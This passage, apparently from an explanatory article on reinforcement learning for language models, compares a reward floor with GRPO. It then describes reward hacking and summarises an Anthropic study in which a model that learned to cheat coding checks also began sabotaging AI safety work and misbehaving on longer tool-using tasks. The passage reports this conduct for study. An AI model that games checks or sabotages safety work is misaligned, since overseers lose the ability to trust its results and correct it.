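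The floor had a modest effect on performance. A model trained on coding problems did slightly worse on new coding problems than with GRPO (65.5% against 67.1%) and slightly better on mathematics (61.7% against 60.2%). A model trained on mathematics gained only 0.2 points on coding. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation, and both models did improve on the subject they weren't trained on, but only slightly. The stronger argument for the floor is that it ensures a failed answer never earns a positive update.

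### When models exploit the check

An automatic check can pass work that is flawed in ways it does not measure. A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yang and colleagues removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from their training data. Code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward in ways the designer did not intend.

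In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study from November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing a check, including by sabotaging work on AI safety. Later training on human feedback improved its behaviour in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

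The wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared when the training instructions described exploiting the check as acceptable, even though the model kept exploiting it. The rewards were the same in both cases, but the model learned different things from them depending on whether the instructions presented the behaviour as permitted or as cheating, a distinction that can't be encoded in a number from an automatic check.
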